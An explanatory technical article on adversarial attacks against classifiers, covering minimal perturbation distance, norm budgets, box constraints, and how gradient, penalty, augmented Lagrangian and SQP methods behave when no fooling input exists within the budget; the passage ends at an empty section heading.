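# Fooling a classifier within a fixed perturbation budget: when no solution exists, and methods that vary the budget

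## When changing the output and staying within the budget conflict

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "normal" for an email. An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes the classifier's answer wrong. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trace the problem back to spam filtering, where a spammer rewrites a message until the filter lets it through. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the same weakness in image classifiers, which a change too small to see can fool. Researchers also use these attacks to measure how robust a classifier is.

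An attack usually has to alter a classifier's output while keeping the change to the input within a stated limit. If the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong lies beyond that limit, no input meets both requirements, and the problem is infeasible. This is common, at least for classifiers with some resistance to attack. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) examined a classifier of handwritten digits that had undergone robust training, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found a successful change for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest.

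### Scores, margins and fooling inputs

A neural network classifier computes one number for each class, its score (also called a logit), and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which users read as probabilities; the order of the classes stays the same. Write f_j(x) for the score of class j at input x, and y for the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

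m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x)

A positive margin means the classifier's answer is correct, and a negative one means that another class scores higher than the correct one. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) builds its attack on this margin. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same difference with the sign reversed, so positive values mean the attack succeeded.

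The perturbation δ is the change added to the input x. If the classifier gets x + δ wrong, x + δ is a fooling input, or adversarial example. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make the score f_t of a class t, chosen in advance, exceed every other score. Carlini and Wagner note that an untargeted attack can be run as a series of targeted ones, by trying every wrong class and keeping the result closest to x.

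A fooling input must also be a valid input. Image files store the brightness of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. Every entry of x + δ must therefore lie in [0,1], which is called a box constraint. Strictly, each entry must also be a multiple of 1/255, but most attacks ignore this and round at the end. Carlini and Wagner found that some of their perturbations were so small that rounding made them fail, and fixed these by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

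### Measuring the size of a change

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. Four are common:

- ℓ0 counts the entries that change at all (strictly speaking it is not a norm, though the name has stuck).
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single entry.

For an image of three pixels and δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes are 2, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. The budget, ε, is the largest size allowed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. A common choice for colour images is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) gives the example of an ℓ1 change of 5 on a small digit image, which sounds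 large but changes each pixel by only about 0.006 when spread evenly.

Most attacks on neural networks use gradients. The gradient of the margin with respect to the input measures how fast the margin rises as each pixel gets brighter, so a short step in the opposite direction lowers the margin. If the step leaves the allowed region, the attack projects the point, which means replacing it with the nearest point inside, and then takes another step. This loop is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses to find strong perturbations during training. For the ℓ∞ norm, projection clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For ℓ2 it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε, and for ℓ0 it keeps the ε entries largest in magnitude and sets the others to zero.

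### The minimal distance

For a given input, let d* be the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier while keeping the input valid:

d* = inf { ‖δ‖ : x + δ fools the classifier and lies in [0,1]ⁿ }

Here n is the number of entries in the input, and "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which equals the minimum when some perturbation attains it. Lowd and Meek defined the minimal adversarial cost of evading a filter in the same way in 2005, and Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) adopt this definition in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call this quantity pointwise robustness and note that the untargeted value is the smallest of the targeted ones.

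Some perturbation meets both requirements exactly when d* ≤ ε. If some δ fools the classifier and has size at most ε, then d* is at most the size of δ, and so at most ε. Conversely, suppose that d* ≤ ε. Because the scores of a standard network vary continuously with the input and the box is closed and bounded, some perturbation fools the classifier with size exactly d*, and so meets both requirements.

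The second half of the argument counts a tie between the correct class and a rival as a success for the attacker, as does *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019). *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) requires a strictly negative margin. The point on the boundary then doesn't qualify, so a budget of exactly d* has no solution, while every larger budget has one. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which looks for a single perturbation that works on a whole set of inputs, avoids ties by requiring a score no higher than about −0.0001. In practice, the difference between these conventions is too small to detect in an experiment.

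### A linear model, worked through

For a neural network d* is hard to compute; Croce and Hein describe the general problem as non-convex and NP-hard. For a linear model with two classes it takes one line of algebra. Let the margin be m(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the weight wᵢ is the amount by which the margin rises when pixel i rises by one unit. Adding δ changes the margin by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an ℓ∞ budget no entry of δ exceeds ε in size, so pixel i can lower the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|, and all the pixels together by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The attacker achieves the full amount by moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. Setting the total equal to the original margin gives

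d* = m(x) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

For other norms, the minimal distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, a formula that *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) states for every ℓp norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm as the largest value of |w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ| over all δ of size at most 1, which is the most that a perturbation of that size can change the margin. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other and ℓ2 is its own dual.

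Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, all mid-grey at 0.5, every weight is 0.02 or −0.02, and the margin is 0.6. The weights' absolute values then sum to 20.

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of the weights | Cheapest way to lower the margin | d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 20 | Move every pixel by the same amount | 0.03 |
| ℓ2 | about 0.632 | Move each pixel in proportion to its weight | about 0.949 |
| ℓ1 | 0.02 | Move only pixels with the largest weight (here, any) | 30 |

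In the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, is enough to change the output, because it allows the margin to fall to about −0.027. A budget of 4/255 is not enough, because no perturbation within it can lower the margin by more than 20 × 4/255, about 0.314. The margin therefore stays at about 0.286 or higher, whichever optimiser is used.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) uses a geometric view of the same thing in its proof. The inputs with margin zero form a hyperplane. If a cube centred on x grows until it first touches this hyperplane, d* is half the cube's width at that point, and at least one corner is always touching.

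With more than two classes, the attacker can target any incorrect class, and d* is the distance to the nearest one. The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that scores 0.6 below the correct one, with weight differences that sum to 20, is 0.03 away, while a class that scores 0.9 below, with weight differences that sum to 45, is 0.02 away.

A network is not linear, but the formula still gives a local estimate of the budget needed, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. *DeepFool* (2015), an early attack, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the class changes. Many networks are piecewise linear, and for these the estimate is exact if the nearest boundary point lies in the same piece as x. Hein and Andriushchenko turn the estimate into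 a guarantee by replacing the gradient at x with the largest gradient in a surrounding ball. Within that ball, any budget below the resulting value is certainly too small to change the class.

### Pixels at the edge of the box

Every pixel in the example had room to change. In real images, black pixels cannot get darker and white pixels cannot get brighter. If lowering the margin would require darkening a black pixel, that pixel contributes nothing.

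If the stuck pixels carry 5 of the 20 units of weight (250 of the 1,000 pixels in the example), only the other 15 units can reduce the margin, and d* rises to 0.6/15 = 0.04. A budget of 8/255 is no longer enough, since it leaves a margin of about 0.129, and the smallest whole number of pixel steps that works is now 11. An attack with the same budget can therefore succeed on one image and fail on another that has the same margin under the same model, because the second has more saturated pixels.

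Pixels can also have some room but not enough. Let rᵢ be the distance that pixel i can travel in the useful direction before it reaches the edge. Hein and Andriushchenko show that in the ℓ∞ case d* is the value of t that solves

|w₁| min(t, r₁) + … + |wₙ| min(t, rₙ) = m(x)

The left side grows with t, but more slowly as each pixel runs out of room, so sorting the pixels by room is enough to solve the equation quickly. If pixels carrying 5 units of weight cannot change, pixels carrying another 5 can change by only 0.02, and pixels carrying the remaining 10 can change freely, the equation becomes 5 × 0.02 + 10t = 0.6, and d* is 0.05.

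Solving the problem without the box and then clipping the answer into the valid range can fail to change the output. In the case with 5 stuck units, the solution without the box moves every pixel by 0.03. Clipping then cancels the moves of the stuck pixels, which leaves the margin at 0.15. Someone who tested only this point would report a failure at 0.03 without learning how much more budget the attack needs. Croce and Hein object to *DeepFool* for this reason, and use an exact projection onto the part of the hyperplane inside the box. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) raises the same objection for ℓ1 attacks that also limit the change to each pixel, because clipping discards part of the perturbation without letting the optimiser use it elsewhere. It instead projects onto all the limits together by shrinking every entry towards zero by a common amount, cutting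 each one to its own limits, and adjusting the common amount until the total fits the budget. Clipping is harmless in a fixed-budget ℓ∞ attack because the allowed region is itself a box, so cutting each entry to its limits is the exact projection.

### Formulations of the problem

The most literal formulation is to find any δ such that

m(x + δ) ≤ 0, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

The task is only to determine whether such a δ exists, so there is nothing to minimise. Tjeng and colleagues build their verifier, a program that either finds a fooling input or proves that none exists, on a version with a strict inequality. The network is robust at x exactly when that version is infeasible. A gradient method cannot directly use the condition that the predicted class differs from y, because it gives no gradient to follow, so Rony and colleagues follow earlier work and express the condition as an inequality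 on the scores.

The fixed-budget problem turns the requirement to change the output into the objective. The attacker maximises the classifier's loss, subject only to the budget and the box. If the loss is the negative of the margin, this means minimising the margin. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, treats the fixed-budget problem as one of the two main families. Its constraints always have a solution, because δ = 0 satisfies them, even at a budget where no fooling input exists. Only the sign of the lowest margin shows whether a fooling input exists. In the linear model with no stuck pixels, the lowest margin at budget ε is 0.6 − 20ε. An optimiser run at 4/255 and another at 8/255 both end at a valid perturbation of full size. The margin is 0.286 in the first run and −0.027 in the second, and only the positive sign shows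 that the first task was impossible.

When the attack optimises the margin itself, the sign of the optimal value shows whether a fooling input exists within the budget. Many attacks instead maximise the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With three or more classes, no cross-entropy threshold separates the inputs that fool the classifier from those that don't. For example, suppose one input within the budget has probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two others, while a second has 0.45 for the correct class, 0.50 for a rival and 0.05 for the third. Only the second fools the classifier, but the first has the higher cross-entropy. An optimiser that maximised the cross-entropy perfectly could therefore still miss a fooling input within the budget.

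The minimum-norm problem instead minimizes the size of δ, subject to the constraints that x + δ fools the classifier and stays in the box. Its optimal value is d*. Rony and colleagues observe that solving this problem is equivalent to solving the first formulation for every ε, which makes it more general and also harder. Once d* is known for an input, it can be compared with any budget without further work. Croce and Hein say a main advantage of their attack is that a single run gives the robust accuracy at every threshold, and hence a whole robustness curve.

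Enlarging the budget only adds admissible perturbations, so the best margin never rises as ε grows, and d* is the budget at which it first reaches zero. One can therefore find d* by bisection, solving the fixed-budget problem at the midpoint of the remaining range and discarding half of the range each time. In the ℓ∞ norm the range is initially 0 to 1, and ten correct answers narrow it to a width of less than a thousandth, about a quarter of a pixel step. Bisection depends on those answers being correct, but attacks on large networks are heuristics for both the fixed-budget and the minimum-perturbation problem. The size of a fooling perturbation found by an attack is therefore an upper bound on d*, and Croce and Hein report that the attacks of their time sometimes overestimated d* drastically.

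A further version introduces the radius as a variable of its own:

minimise t subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ t, m(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

At the optimum, t equals the size of δ, so the answer is again d*. For a linear model and the ℓ∞ norm, this formulation makes every constraint linear, and Hein and Andriushchenko use it to derive their equation for the stuck-pixel case. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* uses it for small networks with the ℓ1 norm, and finds these problems considerably harder for an exact solver than maximising the attack's success within a fixed range, because no budget limits the search. Pintor and colleagues favour it because an algorithm can update the limit and the perturbation in separate steps. Other methods impose neither requirement strictly and minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty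 for failing to fool the classifier.

### When no budget is large enough

Even the minimum-norm problem can have no solution. If no valid input produces the desired output, d* is infinite and raising ε will not help.

For untargeted attacks on images, this hardly ever happens. Any image that the classifier assigns to another class formally counts as a fooling input, however little it resembles x, so its distance from x is an upper bound on d*. If the classifier already gets x wrong, d* = 0.

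Restrictions on what may change can remove every solution. In the linear model, if the pixels carrying 5 units of weight cannot move and those carrying the other 15 can move by only 0.03 each, the margin can fall by at most 0.45, so no budget is enough to overcome a starting margin of 0.6. Croce and Hein's attack, which solves a linear approximation at every step, has to handle this case. When the approximate boundary does not meet the box, the attack uses the corner of the box closest to that boundary. Nelson and colleagues allow an infinite cost for changing features that an attacker needs to keep exactly as they are, and enough of these restrictions could also remove every solution.

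A targeted attack fails at any perturbation budget if the model cannot produce the target. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a speech transcription system. It divides a recording into 50 frames per second and outputs at most one character per frame, so it can never transcribe a one-second clip as a 60-character sentence. Doubled letters lower the limit further, because the system merges repeated characters unless a blank frame separates them. The "ll" in "hello" therefore takes at least three frames.

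Carlini and Wagner's 100% success rate applies to target phrases chosen at random from those that were theoretically possible to reach. The first version of their attack needed an average distortion of −31 decibels relative to the original recording, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They could also reach targets at the full 50 characters a second, but these needed more distortion, averaging −18 decibels.

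## How optimisation behaves when no fooling input lies within the budget

When no perturbation within the budget fools the classifier, most optimisers return a perturbation anyway instead of reporting an error. Which perturbation they return depends on how the method treats the two requirements, fooling the classifier and staying within the budget. A small example is enough to compare the methods.

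Suppose a linear model has margin 1 at the input x, and the weights have dual norm 2. Moving x a distance δ in the most effective direction leaves a margin of

m(δ) = 1 − 2δ

so the minimal distance d* is 0.5. Let the budget be 0.3, and assume that no pixel reaches the edge of the box. The lowest margin within the budget is 0.4, and the problem is infeasible. From here on, δ stands for the distance moved in this one direction, since any other direction lowers the margin more slowly.

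### Methods that enforce the budget

Projected gradient descent moves x by the step size times the slope of the margin. With a step size of 0.05 and a slope of 2, the first three steps bring the perturbation to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The fourth would bring it to 0.4, but projection returns it to 0.3, as it does after every later step. That point solves the fixed-budget problem exactly, so the only signs of infeasibility are that the margin is still 0.4 and that the next step would leave the allowed region. Dividing the remaining margin by the slope gives the extra budget needed, 0.4/2 = 0.2, though for a network this is only an estimate.

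A penalty method turns the fooling condition into a cost. If the budget stays a hard limit, the problem becomes

minimise δ + c · max(0, 1 − 2δ) subject to 0 ≤ δ ≤ 0.3

where c is the penalty weight. Each unit of δ costs 1 and saves 2c. If c is below 0.5, the cheapest choice is not to move at all, and if c is above 0.5, the cheapest choice is to go all the way to 0.3. Raising c further changes nothing, because no perturbation within the budget has a margin below 0.4. A program that starts at c = 1, multiplies c by ten after each failure and gives up after trying 10¹⁰ will solve the problem eleven times and get the same perturbation each time. Without the budget, its first attempt would have returned δ = 0.5.

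A search can reach the ceiling even when a solution exists. With a ceiling of 0.4, the same search would fail even without a budget, because the perturbation would stay at zero. Rony and colleagues cite evidence that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and models, so a ceiling that is high enough for one image may be too low for another.

An augmented Lagrangian method adjusts the weight automatically. It keeps a multiplier μ, which acts as the current price of a positive margin, and a penalty parameter ρ. Each outer step minimises

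δ + (1/2ρ) · max(0, μ + ρ m(δ))²

within the budget, and then replaces μ with max(0, μ + ρ m(δ)). A positive margin therefore raises the price, and a negative one lowers it. With ρ = 1 and μ starting at zero, the method behaves as follows at a budget of 0.6, which is large enough, and at 0.3, which is not:

| Outer step | δ, budget 0.6 | Margin | New μ | δ, budget 0.3 | Margin | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
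| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

At the larger budget, the multiplier settles at 0.5, the amount of perturbation needed to lower the margin by one unit. At the smaller budget, no multiplier is large enough to produce a fooling input, so the multiplier grows by 0.4ρ at every outer step once the perturbation has reached the edge of the budget.

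Many implementations also raise ρ whenever the violation has not shrunk enough since the last outer step. In an infeasible problem the violation stops shrinking, so ρ then rises at every step. If it rises tenfold each time, the increases in the multiplier also grow tenfold, from 0.4 to 4 to 40 and so on. The simple remedy is to stop when ρ passes a threshold. Chiche and Gilbert (2014), in *How the augmented Lagrangian algorithm can deal with an infeasible convex quadratic optimization problem*, object that no threshold suits every problem, that users struggle to choose one even for their own, and that probably nothing is known about the point where the run stops. Their rule instead depends on the change in the violation between outer steps, which tends to zero whether or not the problem has a solution (in the right half of the table, the violation goes from 0.5 to 0.4 and stays there). ρ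 therefore stays bounded, and the run can stop once the violation has settled.

When the classifier is a neural network, a rising multiplier is weaker evidence that no fooling input lies within the budget. Rony and colleagues plot a run on a digit image that did have a fooling input, and the multiplier still spiked repeatedly until they smoothed it with a moving average. Their attack also confines the multiplier to a fixed range, so with a hard budget that was too small, it would stay at the top of the range instead of growing forever.

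### Methods that relax both requirements

Some methods treat the budget as a cost as well. With equal squared penalties, the task is to minimise

max(0, 1 − 2δ)² + max(0, δ − 0.3)²

Between 0.3 and 0.5 both terms are positive, and the slope of their sum is −4(1 − 2δ) + 2(δ − 0.3). This is zero at δ = 0.46, so the method returns that point. The margin there is 0.08, so the classifier is still correct, and the perturbation is 0.16 over budget.

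Multiplying both penalties by a million leaves the point at 0.46, because only their ratio matters. Making the budget penalty ten times heavier moves the point to about 0.357, and making the margin penalty ten times heavier instead moves it to about 0.495. No finite ratio brings it to 0.3 or 0.5. Liang and colleagues warn that penalty methods aren't guaranteed to find a point that satisfies the original constraints, even when one exists.

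The compromise also depends on how the method adds up the two violations:

| Total violation | δ at the minimum | Remaining margin | Amount over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Plain sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Larger of the two | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

With the plain sum, each further unit of δ removes two units of margin and adds one unit of excess, so the sum keeps falling until the classifier is fooled. This result depends on the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary. Dividing every score by ten leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the margin to 0.1 − 0.2δ. The plain sum is then smallest at δ = 0.3, and the sum of squares at about δ = 0.308. Rony and colleagues avoid this dependence by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score.

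Alternating projections measure both violations as distances in the input space, so the scale of the scores does not matter. The method moves the current point to the nearest one that fools the classifier, then to the nearest point within the budget, and repeats. For a linear model, the fooling inputs form a half-space. Projecting onto it moves the point along the gradient's direction by the violation divided by the gradient's length, a one-line formula given in *Inexact Sequential Quadratic Optimization with Penalty Parameter Updates Within the QP Solve* (Burke, Curtis and colleagues, 2018). In the example, the perturbation starts at 0, then alternates between 0.5 and 0.3 forever.

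If the two sets had a point in common, the moves would shrink towards zero. Here they stay at 0.2, which is both the distance between the sets and the amount by which the budget falls short. When both sets are closed and convex and one of them is bounded, the cycle settles on a pair of nearest points. The inputs that fool a neural network need not form a convex set, and finding the nearest one is the minimum-norm problem itself, so in practice an attack would have to use an approximate projection. The gap between the two points it settles on might then exceed the true distance.

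### Inconsistent linearised constraints

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) is a standard family of methods for problems with curved constraints. At the current point, it replaces the objective with a quadratic model and each constraint with its linearisation, a straight-line approximation built from the constraint's value and gradient. It solves this simpler subproblem to get a step p, moves along p, and builds a new subproblem.

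If an attack treats fooling the classifier and staying within the budget as constraints, a basic sequential quadratic programming (SQP) method fails on the example at the first iteration. At δ = 0, the linearised constraints on the step p are 1 − 2p ≤ 0 and p ≤ 0.3, so p must be at least 0.5 and at most 0.3. The subproblem therefore has no solution, and the method has no direction to move in.

The subproblem can also be inconsistent when the original problem has a solution, which *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Method for Optimization with Stochastic Objective Functions* (2023) describes as a well-known limitation of many SQP methods. Suppose the margin is 1 − δ − 10δ² instead. It reaches zero at about 0.27, within the budget, but at the start it falls at a rate of only 1, so the linearised constraint requires a step of 1, which is far over budget. An inconsistent subproblem proves infeasibility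 only if the constraint functions are convex. A convex function never lies below its linearisation, so if the linearised constraints conflict, the true ones must too. A linear margin is convex, but the margin of a deep network generally isn't.

One remedy is elastic mode, which Gill, Murray and Saunders (2005) describe in *SNOPT*. The solver gives each nonlinear constraint extra variables measuring how far the solution may violate it, and adds their sum, multiplied by a weight γ, to the objective. SNOPT enters this mode when a subproblem has no solution or is unbounded, or when the multiplier estimates become large. If the original problem has a solution and γ is large enough, the elastic problem has the same solutions. If the original problem has no solution, the solver tends towards a point with a small total violation. According to *Elastic Weight*, a documentation page for the modelling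 system AIMMS, the default weight is a million times the size of the objective's gradient, and it grows tenfold each time the elastic solution still violates an original constraint. In the infeasible example, the weight rises while the violation stays the same, as in the penalty search.

The norm determines which requirements SNOPT can relax. The solver keeps bounds and linear constraints satisfied throughout and relaxes only the nonlinear ones. An ℓ∞ budget is a set of bounds on individual pixels. If the margin is nonlinear, as it is for a network, SNOPT would keep to the budget and relax the fooling condition, which in the example gives δ = 0.3 with a margin of 0.4. An ℓ2 budget is a nonlinear constraint, so SNOPT can relax both requirements. It adds the violations as a plain sum, and with a large γ the example would end at 0.5, a fooling input that is 0.2 over budget.

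The extra variables make each subproblem somewhat larger. *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method* (2024) uses an elastic form for quadratic programs with learned constraints and reports n + 5p unknowns instead of n + 2p, where n is the number of variables and p is the number of inequality constraints.

*OpenSQP* (Joshy and Hwang, 2025) relaxes the subproblem with a single extra variable η between 0 and 1. The step has to repair only a fraction 1 − η of each current violation, and the objective adds a heavy penalty on η. From δ = 0 in the example, the budget allows a step of 0.3, which repairs 60% of the violation, so η is 0.4. At the new point the budget allows no further movement in the useful direction, so η reaches 1 and the step is zero. The penalty starts at 10⁶ and rises tenfold after every 25 consecutive inconsistent subproblems, up to 10¹². The method declares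 the problem infeasible if its solver cannot solve even the relaxed subproblem. It cannot accept the stalled point as a solution, because its test for success requires every constraint to hold within a small tolerance.

Another remedy, steering, sets the penalty weight at every iteration according to how much progress a step can make on the linearised constraints. *Steering Exact Penalty Methods for Optimization* uses the weight to control how much progress each step does make, and *A Line Search Exact Penalty Method Using Steering Rules* (2009) extends the idea to line-search SQP methods. Burke and colleagues describe a version that solves two subproblems per iteration. The first finds the largest possible reduction in the linearised violation, ignoring the objective. The second includes the objective but must achieve a fixed share of that reduction.

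In the example, with the budget as a hard limit and the perturbation's size as the objective, a step from δ = 0 can reduce the margin by at most 0.6, from 1 to 0.4. A penalty weight below 0.5 produces no movement, and so no reduction. The rule therefore raises the weight past 0.5, and the step goes to δ = 0.3. There the largest possible reduction is zero, so any share of it is also zero, and the rule does not raise the weight again. Steering stops with the weight just above 0.5, whereas the plain penalty search raised it to 10¹⁰. Steering also gives a clearer sign of infeasibility, because it ends with a positive violation that no small step can reduce. Burke and colleagues' own method gets a similar effect by updating the weight while solving a single subproblem, which it need not solve exactly.

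Many neural networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, as the ℓ∞ norm does, which adds a further difficulty. Curtis, Mitchell and Overton, in *A BFGS-SQP method for nonsmooth, nonconvex, constrained optimization*, combine steering with an SQP method designed for such functions. Their software, GRANSO, has no convergence guarantee, but they report that it does very well on hard problems in controller design. Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022), in *NCVX*, present PyGRANSO, a version that computes gradients automatically and can therefore be used to attack neural networks. It checks both the total constraint violation and how close the point is to stationary (roughly, one where no small step improves matters). With a tight tolerance, a run on an infeasible problem can't pass the violation check.

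A third approach, feasibility restoration, temporarily ignores the objective. When a subproblem becomes inconsistent, the solver FilterSQP starts a separate phase that only tries to reduce the constraint violation, and returns to the main problem when the subproblem has a solution again. If the problem is infeasible, that may never happen, and restoration then minimises the violation. Li and Milz (2026), in *A Feasible-Direction-Type Method for Nonconvex Optimization with Infeasible Starts*, similarly use a main step that lowers the objective while limiting any increase in the violation, and a separate step that reduces the violation when necessary.

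### Points of least constraint violation

If no point satisfies the constraints, a sensible substitute is one that violates them as little as possible. Birgin, Martínez and Prudente (2014), in *Optimality properties of an Augmented Lagrangian method on infeasible problems*, describe the ideal result as the point with the best objective value among those with minimal violation. For an attack, this could mean the smallest perturbation among those that come closest to meeting both requirements.

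Chiche and Gilbert prove that the augmented Lagrangian method achieves this for convex quadratic problems. They define a shift as a vector of amounts added to the constraint values, and call it feasible if some point satisfies the shifted constraints. The method converges to the smallest feasible shift, and to the best objective value under that shift, if the shifted problem has a solution. When the penalty parameter is large enough, the error in the shift falls by at least a constant factor per outer step, and a larger parameter makes it fall faster.

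This time the budget is also a relaxed constraint with its own multiplier. With ρ = 1 and both multipliers starting at zero, the perturbation is 0.25 after the first outer step and 0.46 after every later one. The method settles at the same point as the equal squared penalties because it measures a shift by its Euclidean length. The two components of the shift have sizes 0.08 and 0.16, so its length is about 0.179.

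The multipliers never converge. At each outer step, the one on the fooling condition grows by 0.08 and the one on the budget grows by 0.16. The perturbation δ stays still because the two increases cancel. The margin falls by 2 for each unit of δ, so the extra 0.08 on the fooling condition's multiplier pushes δ up with a force of 0.16, and the extra 0.16 on the budget's multiplier pushes it down with the same force.

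Dai and Zhang (2021), in *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization with Least Constraint Violation*, extend the theory to general convex problems. They show that the size of the violation never increases from one outer step to the next and converges to the smallest possible value, as long as the penalty parameter stays above some positive value. They also show that the multipliers must diverge in an infeasible problem, because each update is the penalty parameter times the violation, which doesn't go to zero. These results assume that the dual of the least-violation problem (the problem of choosing the best multipliers for it) has a solution.

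Dai and Zhang leave the non-convex case open, so their theorems cover attacks on linear models under the usual norms but not attacks on deep networks. An attack on a deep network may still show a steady violation and growing multipliers, which is a reason to suspect infeasibility, but no theorem guarantees that the violation it has reached is the smallest possible.

### Why the point may be only a local minimum

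For non-convex problems, the usual guarantee is convergence to an infeasible stationary point, which is a point that violates the constraints and from which no small step reduces the violation, at least to first order. Burke and colleagues prove that their method reaches such a point when a problem is infeasible. Dai and Zhang mention several other methods that converge to such points quickly, including an interior-point method. Fast convergence saves time on an infeasible problem, but it gives no information about other regions of the input space.

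A classifier with one kink is enough to show the difficulty. Let δ now take negative values too, for movement in the opposite direction, and let the margin be

m(δ) = 1 − 2δ − 10 · max(0, −0.1 − δ)

A network with a single ReLU, the unit that replaces negative values with zero, can compute this function. For δ above −0.1, the last term is zero and the margin is still 1 − 2δ. As δ decreases from zero, the margin rises to 1.2 at δ = −0.1, then drops steeply, reaching zero at −0.25 and −0.4 at −0.3. The minimal distance is therefore 0.25, so the budget of 0.3 is large enough to fool the classifier.

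A gradient method that starts at zero with small steps never reaches the nearest fooling input, at −0.25, because the slope leads it in the positive direction, where everything it computes matches the infeasible example. Projected gradient descent stops at 0.3 with a margin of 0.4, the penalty search runs to its ceiling, the multiplier grows by 0.4ρ per outer step, and the first SQP subproblem is inconsistent. Alternating projections would succeed with an exact projection, which would go to the nearest fooling input. With a projection based on the local slope, they too would cycle between 0.3 and 0.5. Every sign of infeasibility can therefore also appear when a fooling input exists but the search misses it. Distinguishing the two cases takes further tests, such as starting from other points or running a verifier.

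Stanford's *EXIT conditions*, which documents the closing messages of the solver SNOPT, advises that users can probably trust the message "the problem is infeasible" when all constraints are linear. With nonlinear constraints, SNOPT has only minimised the violation locally, and points in other regions may satisfy every constraint.

Li and Milz prove a stronger result, a rate at which the violation shrinks, by assuming that the separate step reduces it sufficiently. They show that two standard methods satisfy this assumption under a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. In its usual form, this condition requires a function's gradient to be large wherever the function is well above its minimum, which rules out local minima that are not global. The one-kink classifier fails the condition because its squared violation has a local minimum at 0.46, even though the violation is zero at −0.25. The condition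 may also fail when the classifier is a deep network.

The table shows how each method behaves in the original example, where the margin is 1 − 2δ and no input within the budget of 0.3 fools the classifier.

| Optimiser | Sign of infeasibility | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Stops at the edge of the budget with a positive margin | δ = 0.3, margin 0.4 |
| Penalty on the margin, budget enforced | The search for c reaches its ceiling while the margin stays the same | δ = 0.3, margin 0.4 |
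| Augmented Lagrangian, budget enforced | The multiplier grows by 0.4ρ per outer step | δ = 0.3, margin 0.4 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, both relaxed | The multipliers grow by 0.08ρ and 0.16ρ while δ stays the same | δ = 0.46, margin 0.08 |
| Equal squared penalties | Both violations remain, however large the common weight | δ = 0.46, margin 0.08 |
| Alternating projections | A cycle with a constant gap of 0.2 | δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.5 in turn |
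| SQP without a remedy | The first subproblem has no solution | No step |
| SQP in elastic mode, budget as bounds | The fooling condition stays violated as γ grows | δ = 0.3, margin 0.4 |
| SQP in elastic mode, budget also elastic | The budget stays violated as γ grows | δ = 0.5, margin 0 |
| SQP with steering, budget enforced | No small step reduces the remaining violation | δ = 0.3, margin 0.4 |
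| SQP with feasibility restoration | Restoration ends with a positive violation | A point of least violation, which depends on the measure |

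## Relaxing one of the two requirements

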